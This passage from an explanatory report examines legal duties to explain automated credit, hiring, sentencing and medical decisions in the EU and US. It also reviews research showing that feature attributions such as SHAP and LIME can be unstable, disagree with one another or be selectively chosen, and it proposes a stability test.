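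The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true. Accuracy was also in dispute in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), whose headnote lists "Verification of the accuracy of the information provided" among its subjects. But a true explanation can still be selective. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have got the customer the contract, the agency could mention only the income.

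#### Trade secrets

Customers can rarely test an explanation themselves, because companies often treat their scoring methods as trade secrets. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that, under the Court's ruling, a company claiming a trade secret must turn to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. The Court also found that the GDPR was incompatible with an Austrian provision that generally denied access to information whenever this would reveal a trade secret.

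This procedure lets an authority or court compare the explanation with the scoring system, but only if it has the skill and asks for enough material. An official who sees only the formula and the list of reasons may not notice that the list is unfaithful. Running the model on altered copies of the customer's record would be a much better check.

If the explanation turns out to be false, the authority can order the company to correct it and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The customer can also claim compensation for any damage. These remedies don't automatically reverse the refusal, which she has to contest separately.

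### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions, so a company may avoid it by having an employee genuinely consider each case. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies even if a person makes the final choice. It covers decisions that an organization bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Someone affected by such a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

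Software that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the customer in the Austrian case would still rely on the GDPR.

The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. They moved the start of obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. This delay appears not to cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. The Act's general start date is still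 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

On the most natural reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A company could object that Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the delayed part. If a court agreed, Article 86 would cover nothing until December 2027. For now, it is safer for anyone who can also rely on the GDPR to do so.

Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to be accurate. A false explanation could hardly be "meaningful", but the person gets no access to the model and the Article sets no method for checking. An authority would need logs and technical documentation to check properly, and the duties to keep them are in the delayed part of the Act. A person who suspects a false explanation can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, and the penalty depends largely on national law.

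### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before feature attributions existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary also states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

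This is a clear requirement of truth, but more than one list can satisfy it. The commentary gives two acceptable methods for picking reasons from a points system. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Here are invented figures for the car loan, where the passing mark is 100 points:

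| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Card balances | 30 | 35 | 5 | 44 | 14 |
| Income | 35 | 36 | 1 | 42 | 7 |
| Total | 85 | 101 | 16 | 110 | 25 |

A lender that gives two reasons would cite credit history and card balances under the first method, and card balances and income under the second. Both lists are true. In a simple points system, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed, and the two comparison groups are two choices of reference data. The regulation therefore lets the lender choose a method, which can change the reasons, and the applicant will not normally learn which one it used.

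The lender also does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of credit history" without saying how much longer the history should have been. She can check that her credit history is short, but she cannot tell from the notice whether a longer one would have got her the loan.

#### The consumer bureau's guidance on AI

In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that a lender may not use a model so complicated that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In Circular 2023-03, the bureau added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on its sample form if it isn't the real one.

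That footnote is unusually direct about faithfulness. But the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should first check that it has not been withdrawn. The basic duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons cannot defend itself by saying that its software produced them.

Regulators can examine the lender's model, and an applicant who sues can ask for documents and data during the case. If the lender's reasons are false, she can claim her actual losses and, in an individual suit, punitive damages of up to $10,000, but she is not entitled to the loan. Regulation B excuses an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it and corrects it once discovered. A lender might argue that this exception covers an unstable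 explanation. That argument looks weak if the lender never checked whether its software gave the same reasons twice, because it would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable.

### Evidence for or against discrimination

The reasons in a notice can be accurate even if the lender's model discriminates, so a claim of discrimination requires different proof. US employment law is the clearest example. A plaintiff claiming disparate treatment argues that an employer treated them worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact argues that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate business justification, whatever the employer intended.

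An employer might answer a disparate treatment claim with a feature attribution that ranks "years of experience" first and sex last. The plaintiff can test this directly if the court gives them access to the model. If changing the years of experience leaves the decision the same, and changing only the applicant's sex reverses it, the attribution hurts the employer's defense more than it helps. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that if a jury disbelieves an employer's stated reason, it may infer from that disbelief and the plaintiff's initial evidence that the real reason was discrimination.

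The jury does not have to draw that inference. An employer that honestly relied on an unstable explanation may persuade the jury that it made a mistake. That will be much harder for an employer that ran the software repeatedly and kept the best list. A record of every run would help the jury tell the two cases apart.

Attributions are less useful in disparate impact claims, which start from a comparison of outcomes. If a hiring model accepts 60% of men and 30% of women, that gap exists even if the attribution to sex is small. The model may disadvantage women through career breaks or part-time work, and it may not have sex as an input. However, the plaintiff usually has to identify the specific practice that causes the gap. A high attribution to career breaks could suggest where to look, and the plaintiff could then rerun the model with career breaks removed from every record to see how much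 the gap narrows.

Comparing outcomes requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and companies often lack that information or hesitate to use it. Orrick notes that the EU's Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases. This change may do more to expose discrimination than another list of top reasons.

### State v. Loomis and the secret risk score

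The leading American case on secret risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected to a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. Before sentencing, the court received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

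The maker of COMPAS would not disclose how it weighted the factors because it considered its method a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not check whether the scores were accurate. He also objected that the tool considered gender. The court rejected both arguments and upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record that went into the scores, and that using gender made them more accurate.

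Checking the inputs is a much weaker test than checking the explanation. Loomis could have pointed out an arrest that wasn't his, but he could not have found out how much it had raised his score. Even with a list of top reasons, the 23-year-old man from the invented bail hearing can confirm only that he has four earlier arrests and no steady job, not that these produced his score of 8.

The court limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must include warnings that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a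 significant problem in the case.

*Loomis* therefore does not require anyone to explain a score, let alone explain it accurately. A defendant in Wisconsin can get a new sentencing hearing by showing that the judge relied on inaccurate information, but it is very hard to show that a secret calculation went wrong. Neither *Loomis* nor the Austrian case settles what a court should do with a false feature attribution, because Loomis had no attribution to contest and the Austrian customer was still trying to get an explanation.

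### Explanations as expert evidence at trial

At a federal trial in the United States, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence controls testimony by experts. The side offering the expert must show the judge that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

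Suppose a data scientist testifies for the lender that a SHAP analysis found no sign of bias. The judge has to consider both SHAP as a method and how this expert used it, including the choice of reference data. A peer-reviewed paper on SHAP cannot settle whether the expert applied it reliably in this case. Showing that the credit score predicts defaults well isn't enough either, because the attribution is a separate output with its own method and settings, and it may misrepresent the model even when the score is accurate.

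Rule 702 requires reliability, but a reliable method can still produce a wrong answer in a particular case. The other side can try to show this by questioning the expert, requesting the underlying data and calling its own expert. The jury never hears an analysis that the judge finds unreliable, but if the judge admits a false one, the main protection is that the jury may recognize that it is false.

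#### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

These protections depend on having an expert testify. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules. Its *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the worry that someone could present AI output through a witness who merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. A loan officer who reads the top reasons from a screen would be such a witness.

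In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707 on "machine-generated evidence" and voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Under the published version, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same evidence. The rule would not cover simple scientific instruments, and the law firm Proskauer gives thermometers and scales as examples.

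The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The agenda book for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records more than 70 written comments, as well as testimony at two hearings.

Supporters of the rule, including the American College of Trial Lawyers, argued that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Lawyers also warned that judges were accepting this evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

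The Department of Justice replied that existing rules already cover AI evidence and that the new rule would probably create problems "where few problems currently exist". Its first point is only partly right. According to Furman's report, Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. The comments did not settle how often AI evidence is offered without expert testimony.

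Other critics thought the rule was badly drafted. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that the term "machine-generated" could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Testimony in an Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules hearing packet objected to borrowing wording designed for human experts and urged the committee to write standards for machines. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A party might take the rule as permission to submit a printout in place of an expert who can be questioned.

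Another objection, reported by Proskauer, was that parties with little money could not afford the technical experts needed to analyse complex systems. This is a serious problem for people such as the loan applicant. Without the rule, though, she might have to hire an expert to challenge a printout that the lender never had to defend.

#### The revised draft

On 7 May 2026 the committee considered the comments and decided not to advance the rule. It preferred a revised draft that replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. Under this draft, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

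The draft's explanatory note deals directly with systems that nobody can explain. In most such cases the judge should find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party could overcome the problem with an expert who shows how developers trained the system, and with validation studies that establish a low error rate. The note also tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data represent the relevant population
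- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether the output can be reproduced or audited
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why the process works.

This is a sensible list, but a party could still offer a post hoc explanation, such as a SHAP chart, as proof that its system is explainable, and the note includes no instruction to check whether the chart is faithful to the model. The opposing party could use the questions about access and reproducibility to challenge the chart, but an error rate for the model's predictions would not help, because it does not measure the chart's faithfulness.

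Even if Rule 707 had been in force, it would not have helped Loomis or the man at the bail hearing. The federal evidence rules do not bind state courts, and even in federal court only the rules on privilege apply to sentencing and bail. A risk score can therefore influence whether someone goes to prison without passing the reliability test that would apply in a federal trial, even one over a car loan.

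#### The position in autumn 2026

Furman's report to the Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, listed Rule 707 only as an information item for the meeting on 3 and 4 June 2026. Proskauer reports that the committee decided not to recommend action and sent the rule back for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

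The committee then arranged to hear from technology and legal experts in October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* urged it to ask whether parties can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine, even if the evidence has met the standard for admission. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Deepfakes are a separate problem because their makers hide the use of AI, whereas Rule 707 concerns evidence that its owner admits came from AI. The outlook for both projects is poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules.

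Some scholars would close the gap differently. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. Furman's committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Bellin replies that hearsay law has a well-developed framework for deciding which statements to admit.

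For now, a party challenging an AI explanation in a federal trial must rely on the existing rules. If an expert presents the explanation, the party can demand proof of reliability under Rule 702. If a loan officer reads it from a screen, the party can argue that it is really expert evidence and should meet the same standard, but the judge may disagree.

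## How the choice of method changes the explanation

In the ward example, lactate ranked above age because the software compared the 80-year-old patient with the other patients on her ward. The hospital could reasonably compare her with intensive-care patients instead, for example if her doctors are deciding whether to move her to intensive care. Suppose those patients have an average lactate of 3.5 and an average age of 62. Under the original formula, 2 × lactate + 0.1 × age, their average score is 7 + 6.2 = 13.2, which leaves only 2.8 points of her score to divide between lactate and age.

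| Input | Patient | Intensive-care average | Difference | Weight | Attribution | Attribution using the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Age | 80 | 62 | 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | | | 2.8 | 7.0 |

Age now ranks first, although the patient, the model and her score of 16 haven't changed. Both lists are correct, because lactate accounts for most of the gap between her score and the ward's average, and age for most of the gap between her score and the intensive-care average. But a screen that shows only "age, lactate" doesn't show which average was used, and whoever sets up the software chooses that average.

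### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this freedom makes post hoc explanations unsuitable in adversarial contexts, such as the dispute over the car loan. They contrast these with cooperative contexts, in which everyone involved wants the same thing. For example, a developer looking for faults in her own model has no reason to choose a misleading explanation.

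Their argument starts from the purpose of explanations in law. An explanation helps someone contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true. For a complicated model, however, there is no single true attribution, only many defensible ones. The provider can pick whichever suits it, and a recipient who objects has no correct answer to hold up against it. The provider has four choices:

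- the explanation method, such as LIME or SHAP
- the method's settings, such as the width that LIME uses to weight its altered copies
- the reference data
- the model itself, since many models solve the same problem about equally well.

### Why there is no single correct attribution

The ward's model with the 4-point bonus for patients who have both a high lactate and an age above 70 shows why. It puts this patient 11 points above the ward average. Here are three reasonable ways to measure how much each input contributed:

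| Rule | Lactate | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Reset one input to the ward average and see how far the score falls | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Multiply the slope at the patient's values by her difference from the average | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The Shapley rule splits the bonus between the two inputs, while the reset rule gives all of it to each. The slope rule gives it to neither, because a tiny change in lactate or age would not take away her bonus. All of these numbers follow correctly from the same formula, so the choice between them depends on what someone wants from an explanation. Someone who wants the attributions to add up to 11, for example, has a good reason to choose Shapley values over the other two.

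Bordt and colleagues compare choosing an explanation method to clustering, the task of sorting data into groups. Researchers can reject an absurd grouping or an explanation method that ignores the model, but they often have no objective way to choose between two sensible groupings or two sensible methods.

Two analysts can get different explanations even if they both use SHAP. Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways to fill in a missing input. The software can draw its value from the reference data regardless of the patient's other values, or only from cases that match her on the inputs already known. The results differ when inputs are related. Suppose the patient's record includes a nurse's rating of how worrying she looks, which the formula ignores. The first approach gives the rating an attribution of zero. The second gives it a nonzero attribution, because patients with worrying ratings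 tend to have higher lactate, so a worrying rating raises the expected score. A vendor could use the second approach to suggest that its software takes account of nurses' judgement, even though changing the rating would never change the score.

### One decision, several explanations

Bordt and colleagues used standard public datasets to show the choices a provider has. They trained a model on US census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then explained one person's prediction with two versions of SHAP, with LIME and with DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals. The four explanations differed markedly. For example, the standard version of SHAP gave a large attribution to the person's age, while DiCE gave its largest attribution to capital gains.

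Bordt and colleagues agree with the objection that these methods measure different things and so do not really contradict each other, and reply that this is their point. An applicant who receives one list of reasons doesn't know which reasons the other methods would have given.

Counterfactual explanations leave at least as much room for choice. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals. A lender that doesn't want to mention one input can probably give a true counterfactual about another. Counterfactuals also depend on the model. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that changed a tree-based model's decision also changed a linear model's, even though both models had originally made the same decision.

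Attributions also differed between two models of diabetes progression, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). The models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but for a patient on whom they agreed, SHAP gave clearly different explanations.

Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real breast tumour diagnoses, and it was 96% accurate. They trained another on the same data with random labels, so it learned nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart. A doctor who finds an explanation reasonable therefore can't conclude from it that the model has learned anything about cancer.

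All of these demonstrations use a few small datasets, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Bordt and colleagues also think that an outside examiner should not spend time on the provider's explanations. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the examiner has to be able to run the model on chosen cases, and anyone who can do that could test the decisions directly instead. They call the explanations "useless" in that case. This goes slightly too far, because an examiner can still use an attribution to choose which inputs to test first, but they are right that the direct test is better evidence.

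### Is medicine cooperative?

Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree". Their example is a company that builds software for detecting skin cancer and works closely with the doctors who use it. They also treat the developer of a system and its user as one party, because their interests typically align. This makes sense for a bank that builds its own credit model, but it is less safe for a hospital that buys software from a vendor. Here are three invented cases:

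- **A vendor wants the hospital to renew its contract.** Doctors will probably find "lactate, age" more impressive than "age, lactate", so the vendor has a reason to choose the ward as the reference data.
- **An insurer stops paying for a hospital stay** because its model predicts that the patient can safely go home. The patient and her doctor want to contest this, so they are in the same position as the loan applicant.
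- **A drug maker sponsors a free prescribing tool.** In the typhoid example, the top two reasons for azithromycin were true but had nothing to do with why the model preferred it to ceftriaxone. A sponsor whose drug comes out on top has little reason to show the comparison between drugs, which would invite doctors to question it.

None of these companies would have to falsify a number. The cases show that they would have a motive and an opportunity, but not that real companies behave this way.

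People's interests in an explanation can also change after the software produces it. An explanation that a hospital saved to help its doctors may become evidence when a patient sues, and the hospital and the patient then want different things from it. A reviewer should therefore ask who chose the explanation and what they gain if the reader believes it, rather than whether the setting is medical.

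### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often explanation methods conflict. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Twenty-four of the 25 thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared more about whether the methods named the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same sign.

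Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures that compare the top *k* inputs on two lists. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* inputs that appear on both lists. Rank agreement counts a shared input only if it has the same position on both, and sign agreement counts it only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction on both.

They then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset contained seven inputs for each of 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The researchers calculated the SHAP values for this dataset exactly and ran the other sampling methods until their results stabilized, so random sampling did not cause the disagreement.

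The methods generally disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs, and more still on news text, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same positions. On images, methods could agree well about large regions and hardly at all about individual pixels. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large regions (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), while two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

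#### How practitioners settle it

In a separate part of the study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they were asked which one, if either, they would rely on. They chose SHAP 66.7% of the time and a simple gradient method only 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables of data (23%).

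None of these reasons shows that the chosen explanation is faithful, and a match with intuition shows only that it is plausible. A provider can also defend almost any method by citing common practice.

In the study, 86% of practitioners either settled disagreements by arbitrary rules or did not know how to settle them, but this figure is based on only 14 people. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two tried to measure faithfulness.

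### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that people cannot simply trust SHAP for one of the most common uses of an attribution, inferring what the model would do if an input changed. Picking SHAP therefore does not settle disagreements between methods for that purpose.

Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference average. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, each input's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

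The idea behind the proof is simple enough to show with two invented models that use only lactate:

| Lactate | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (every reference patient) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 (this patient) | 8 | 8 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 7 |

Because SHAP is complete, lactate's attribution must be 8 − 3 = 5 in both models. But if the patient's lactate rose to 4.5, her score would go up under model A and down under model B. A doctor who sees only this attribution cannot tell which model the hospital is using.

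Bilodeau and colleagues show that this happens very generally. If the models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, then for any behaviour near the patient and any attribution, some model behaves that way and receives that attribution. It only has to behave differently further from the patient, where some of the reference cases are.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with lactate. Let *specificity* be the lowest chance of answering correctly for any rising model, and *sensitivity* the lowest chance for any falling model. The theorem states that

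$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gets ½ for both, which already reaches this limit. The attribution therefore provides no guarantee beyond guessing.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply if the reader knows that the model is linear. Ordinary training might rarely produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks trained on real data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still did only about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The researchers recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and rerunning the model as often as the question requires.

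### Newer evidence on models and reruns

Krishna and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the method. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, did the reverse, training four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets. He or she then compared the models' SHAP rankings for cases on which all five agreed. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based and a linear model.

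For COMPAS defendants whom both types of model rated as high risk, the main reason was typically prior convictions under the tree-based model and age under the linear one. A developer who had done nothing improper could therefore give the 23-year-old man at the bail hearing either reason. He would need to check his criminal record if the reason was prior convictions, or object to the use of his age if it was age.

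Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes these differences, not chance during training. The main evidence is a control in which XGBoost, a tree-based model, gave identical rankings when trained with different random seeds. This control is weak because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the study was probably comparing a model with itself. The study also found substantial disagreement in 34.4% of comparisons between neural networks, which suggests that chance matters too.

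Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, emphasized retraining much more. When two inputs are closely related, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income and the next a model that relies mostly on the ratio. A ranking of the two inputs that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. They gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and free of ties at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

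These results concern an input's average importance over many cases, so the 68% does not measure how often the reasons given for a single patient would change. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This is good advice for a scientist who wants to know what predicts loan defaults, but it does not help a lender much, because the lender has to give the factors its own model used for a particular applicant.

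How developers prepare the data can also change the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that grouping people's ages into bands could move age by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking.

SHAP can give different reasons from one run to the next even when the model, the method and the data preparation stay the same. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same cases, drawing a new sample of 100 reference cases each time. One loan applicant got two lists whose top three reasons had nothing in common. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top reason differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. Explanations were much more stable for the same kind of network on two smaller datasets, where the usual top reason stayed first about 96–97% of the time. Confident predictions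 did not reliably have stable explanations.

#### Tests against a known answer

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tried to find out which methods are right by generating artificial data from known formulas. With a linear formula, SHAP's ranking of the inputs had a correlation of 0.64 with the intended ranking, and LIME's had 0.70. When the inputs interacted, SHAP's correlation fell to 0.47 and LIME's to 0.23. SHAP also gave about half of the total attribution to inputs that had no effect in the formula.

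These numbers are limited evidence, for three reasons. For the nonlinear formulas, Katakam defines the correct attribution as the slope multiplied by the input's value, which is one of the rules being compared. The benchmark also checks attributions against the formula that generated the data, but the trained network may have learned something else. Finally, Katakam proposed the method that did best on most measures.

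According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), existing tests of explanation methods for tabular data either assess only an input's overall importance or do not carry over from one method to another.

### A stability test

A reviewer can test how much a list of reasons depends on choices that nobody has justified, even though they cannot look up the correct attribution. This requires access to the model or a provider who will run the test and hand over every result.

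1. Save the model, the person's record and the prediction. Write down the planned comparisons before running any of them, so that nobody can quietly drop the inconvenient ones.
2. Rerun the same software with the same settings, changing only the random seed and any random sample of reference cases.
3. Switch to at least one other set of reference data that a reasonable person might have chosen, such as intensive-care patients instead of the ward.
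4. Change the main settings, one at a time, and then try a different method.
5. If the developer can retrain the model, repeat the explanation for at least five models that are about equally accurate and give this person the same prediction.

Hwang and colleagues used five runs, which is enough to catch severe instability but little else. If the top reason changes in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five runs will show the usual one, compared with about 4% for 30 runs. Computing time rarely justifies doing fewer. In one of their set-ups, explaining 9,000 cases once took about 24 hours, or roughly 10 seconds per case, so 30 runs for one person would take about five minutes.

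#### Which measure to report

The most useful measure is the share of the top three reasons that two runs have in common. The reviewer should also report how often the top reason changes and whether any of the top reasons changes sign. The distance between the raw attributions is a poor substitute. When Hwang and colleagues used it, practically no comparisons exceeded their threshold for disagreement, but up to 49% did when they looked at the top three reasons instead.

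The overlap between two explanations means little unless it is compared with the overlap expected by chance. If a model has 10 inputs, two random lists of three will share 30% of their inputs on average. If it has only seven inputs, as in the COMPAS data, two lists of five must share at least three, so the overlap cannot fall below 60%.

#### How to read the result

| What happens to the top reasons | What it suggests | What to do |
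|---|---|---|
| They change between identical reruns | The software is sampling too little | Use more samples or an exact calculation, and do not cite the order until it settles |
| They change with the reference data | The list depends on the comparison | State the comparison beside the list and ask who chose it |
| They change with the settings or method | The ranking reflects how the provider measured importance | Do not cite the ranking; test the disputed inputs directly |
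| They change between equally good models | The list may be true of this model, but it is weak evidence about the person | Do not present it as a medical or factual reason |
| They stay the same | The list is stable | Check whether it is faithful |

Thackshanaramana suggests cut-offs for comparisons between models. When the average rank correlation among four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time. When it was below 0.5, the fifth agreed only 34.1% of the time. The cut-offs are rules of thumb fitted to that study's data. For a single decision, it is safer to check the particular reason someone wants to cite. If lactate drops out of the top three in 10 of 30 runs, a doctor shouldn't cite it, even if the average correlation is high.

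A stable explanation can still be false. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random reference cases with a small set of typical ones, the reruns became much more consistent. But on the large credit dataset, the top three in 78% to 90% of the resulting lists differed substantially from the top three they got using all of the training data.

Agreement between methods does not prove that an explanation is correct, because developers can train a model to produce that agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to do this, with a setting that adjusts how much the methods disagree.

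The reviewer should therefore finish by changing the inputs that the list names and running the model again. Suppose the list ranks lactate first, but the patient's score stays the same when her lactate is reset to the ward average. Either the list is wrong, or another input is enough to keep the score high without lactate. Changing lactate and the other input together will usually show which is true.

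## How small changes to an input can change the explanation

A slight change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to see, can change the explanation even when the model, the explanation method and the reference data stay the same. For example, a hospital might run the same chest X-ray through a pneumonia detector twice, once straight from the scanner and once after compressing the file. The detector could return a score of 80% both times, while the saliency map highlights the left lung the first time and the right shoulder the second.

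### An example with two inputs

Suppose a model gives a patient one subscore for signs of infection, $x_1$, and another for signs of heart failure, $x_2$, and reports the larger of the two:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$$

A patient's subscores are 1.00 for infection and 0.99 for heart failure, so the model reports the higher subscore, 1.00. A tiny change in the infection subscore would change the output by the same amount, while a tiny change in the heart failure subscore would not affect it, so the gradient attributes the output only to infection. If measurement noise shifts each subscore by 0.01, making infection 0.99 and heart failure 1.00, the output is still 1.00, but the gradient now attributes it only to heart failure.

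Here are the attributions from three methods, using a patient whose two values are both zero as the reference case. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference case to the patient, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two.

| Method | Infection at (1.00, 0.99) | Heart failure at (1.00, 0.99) | Infection at (0.99, 1.00) | Heart failure at (0.99, 1.00) |
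|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

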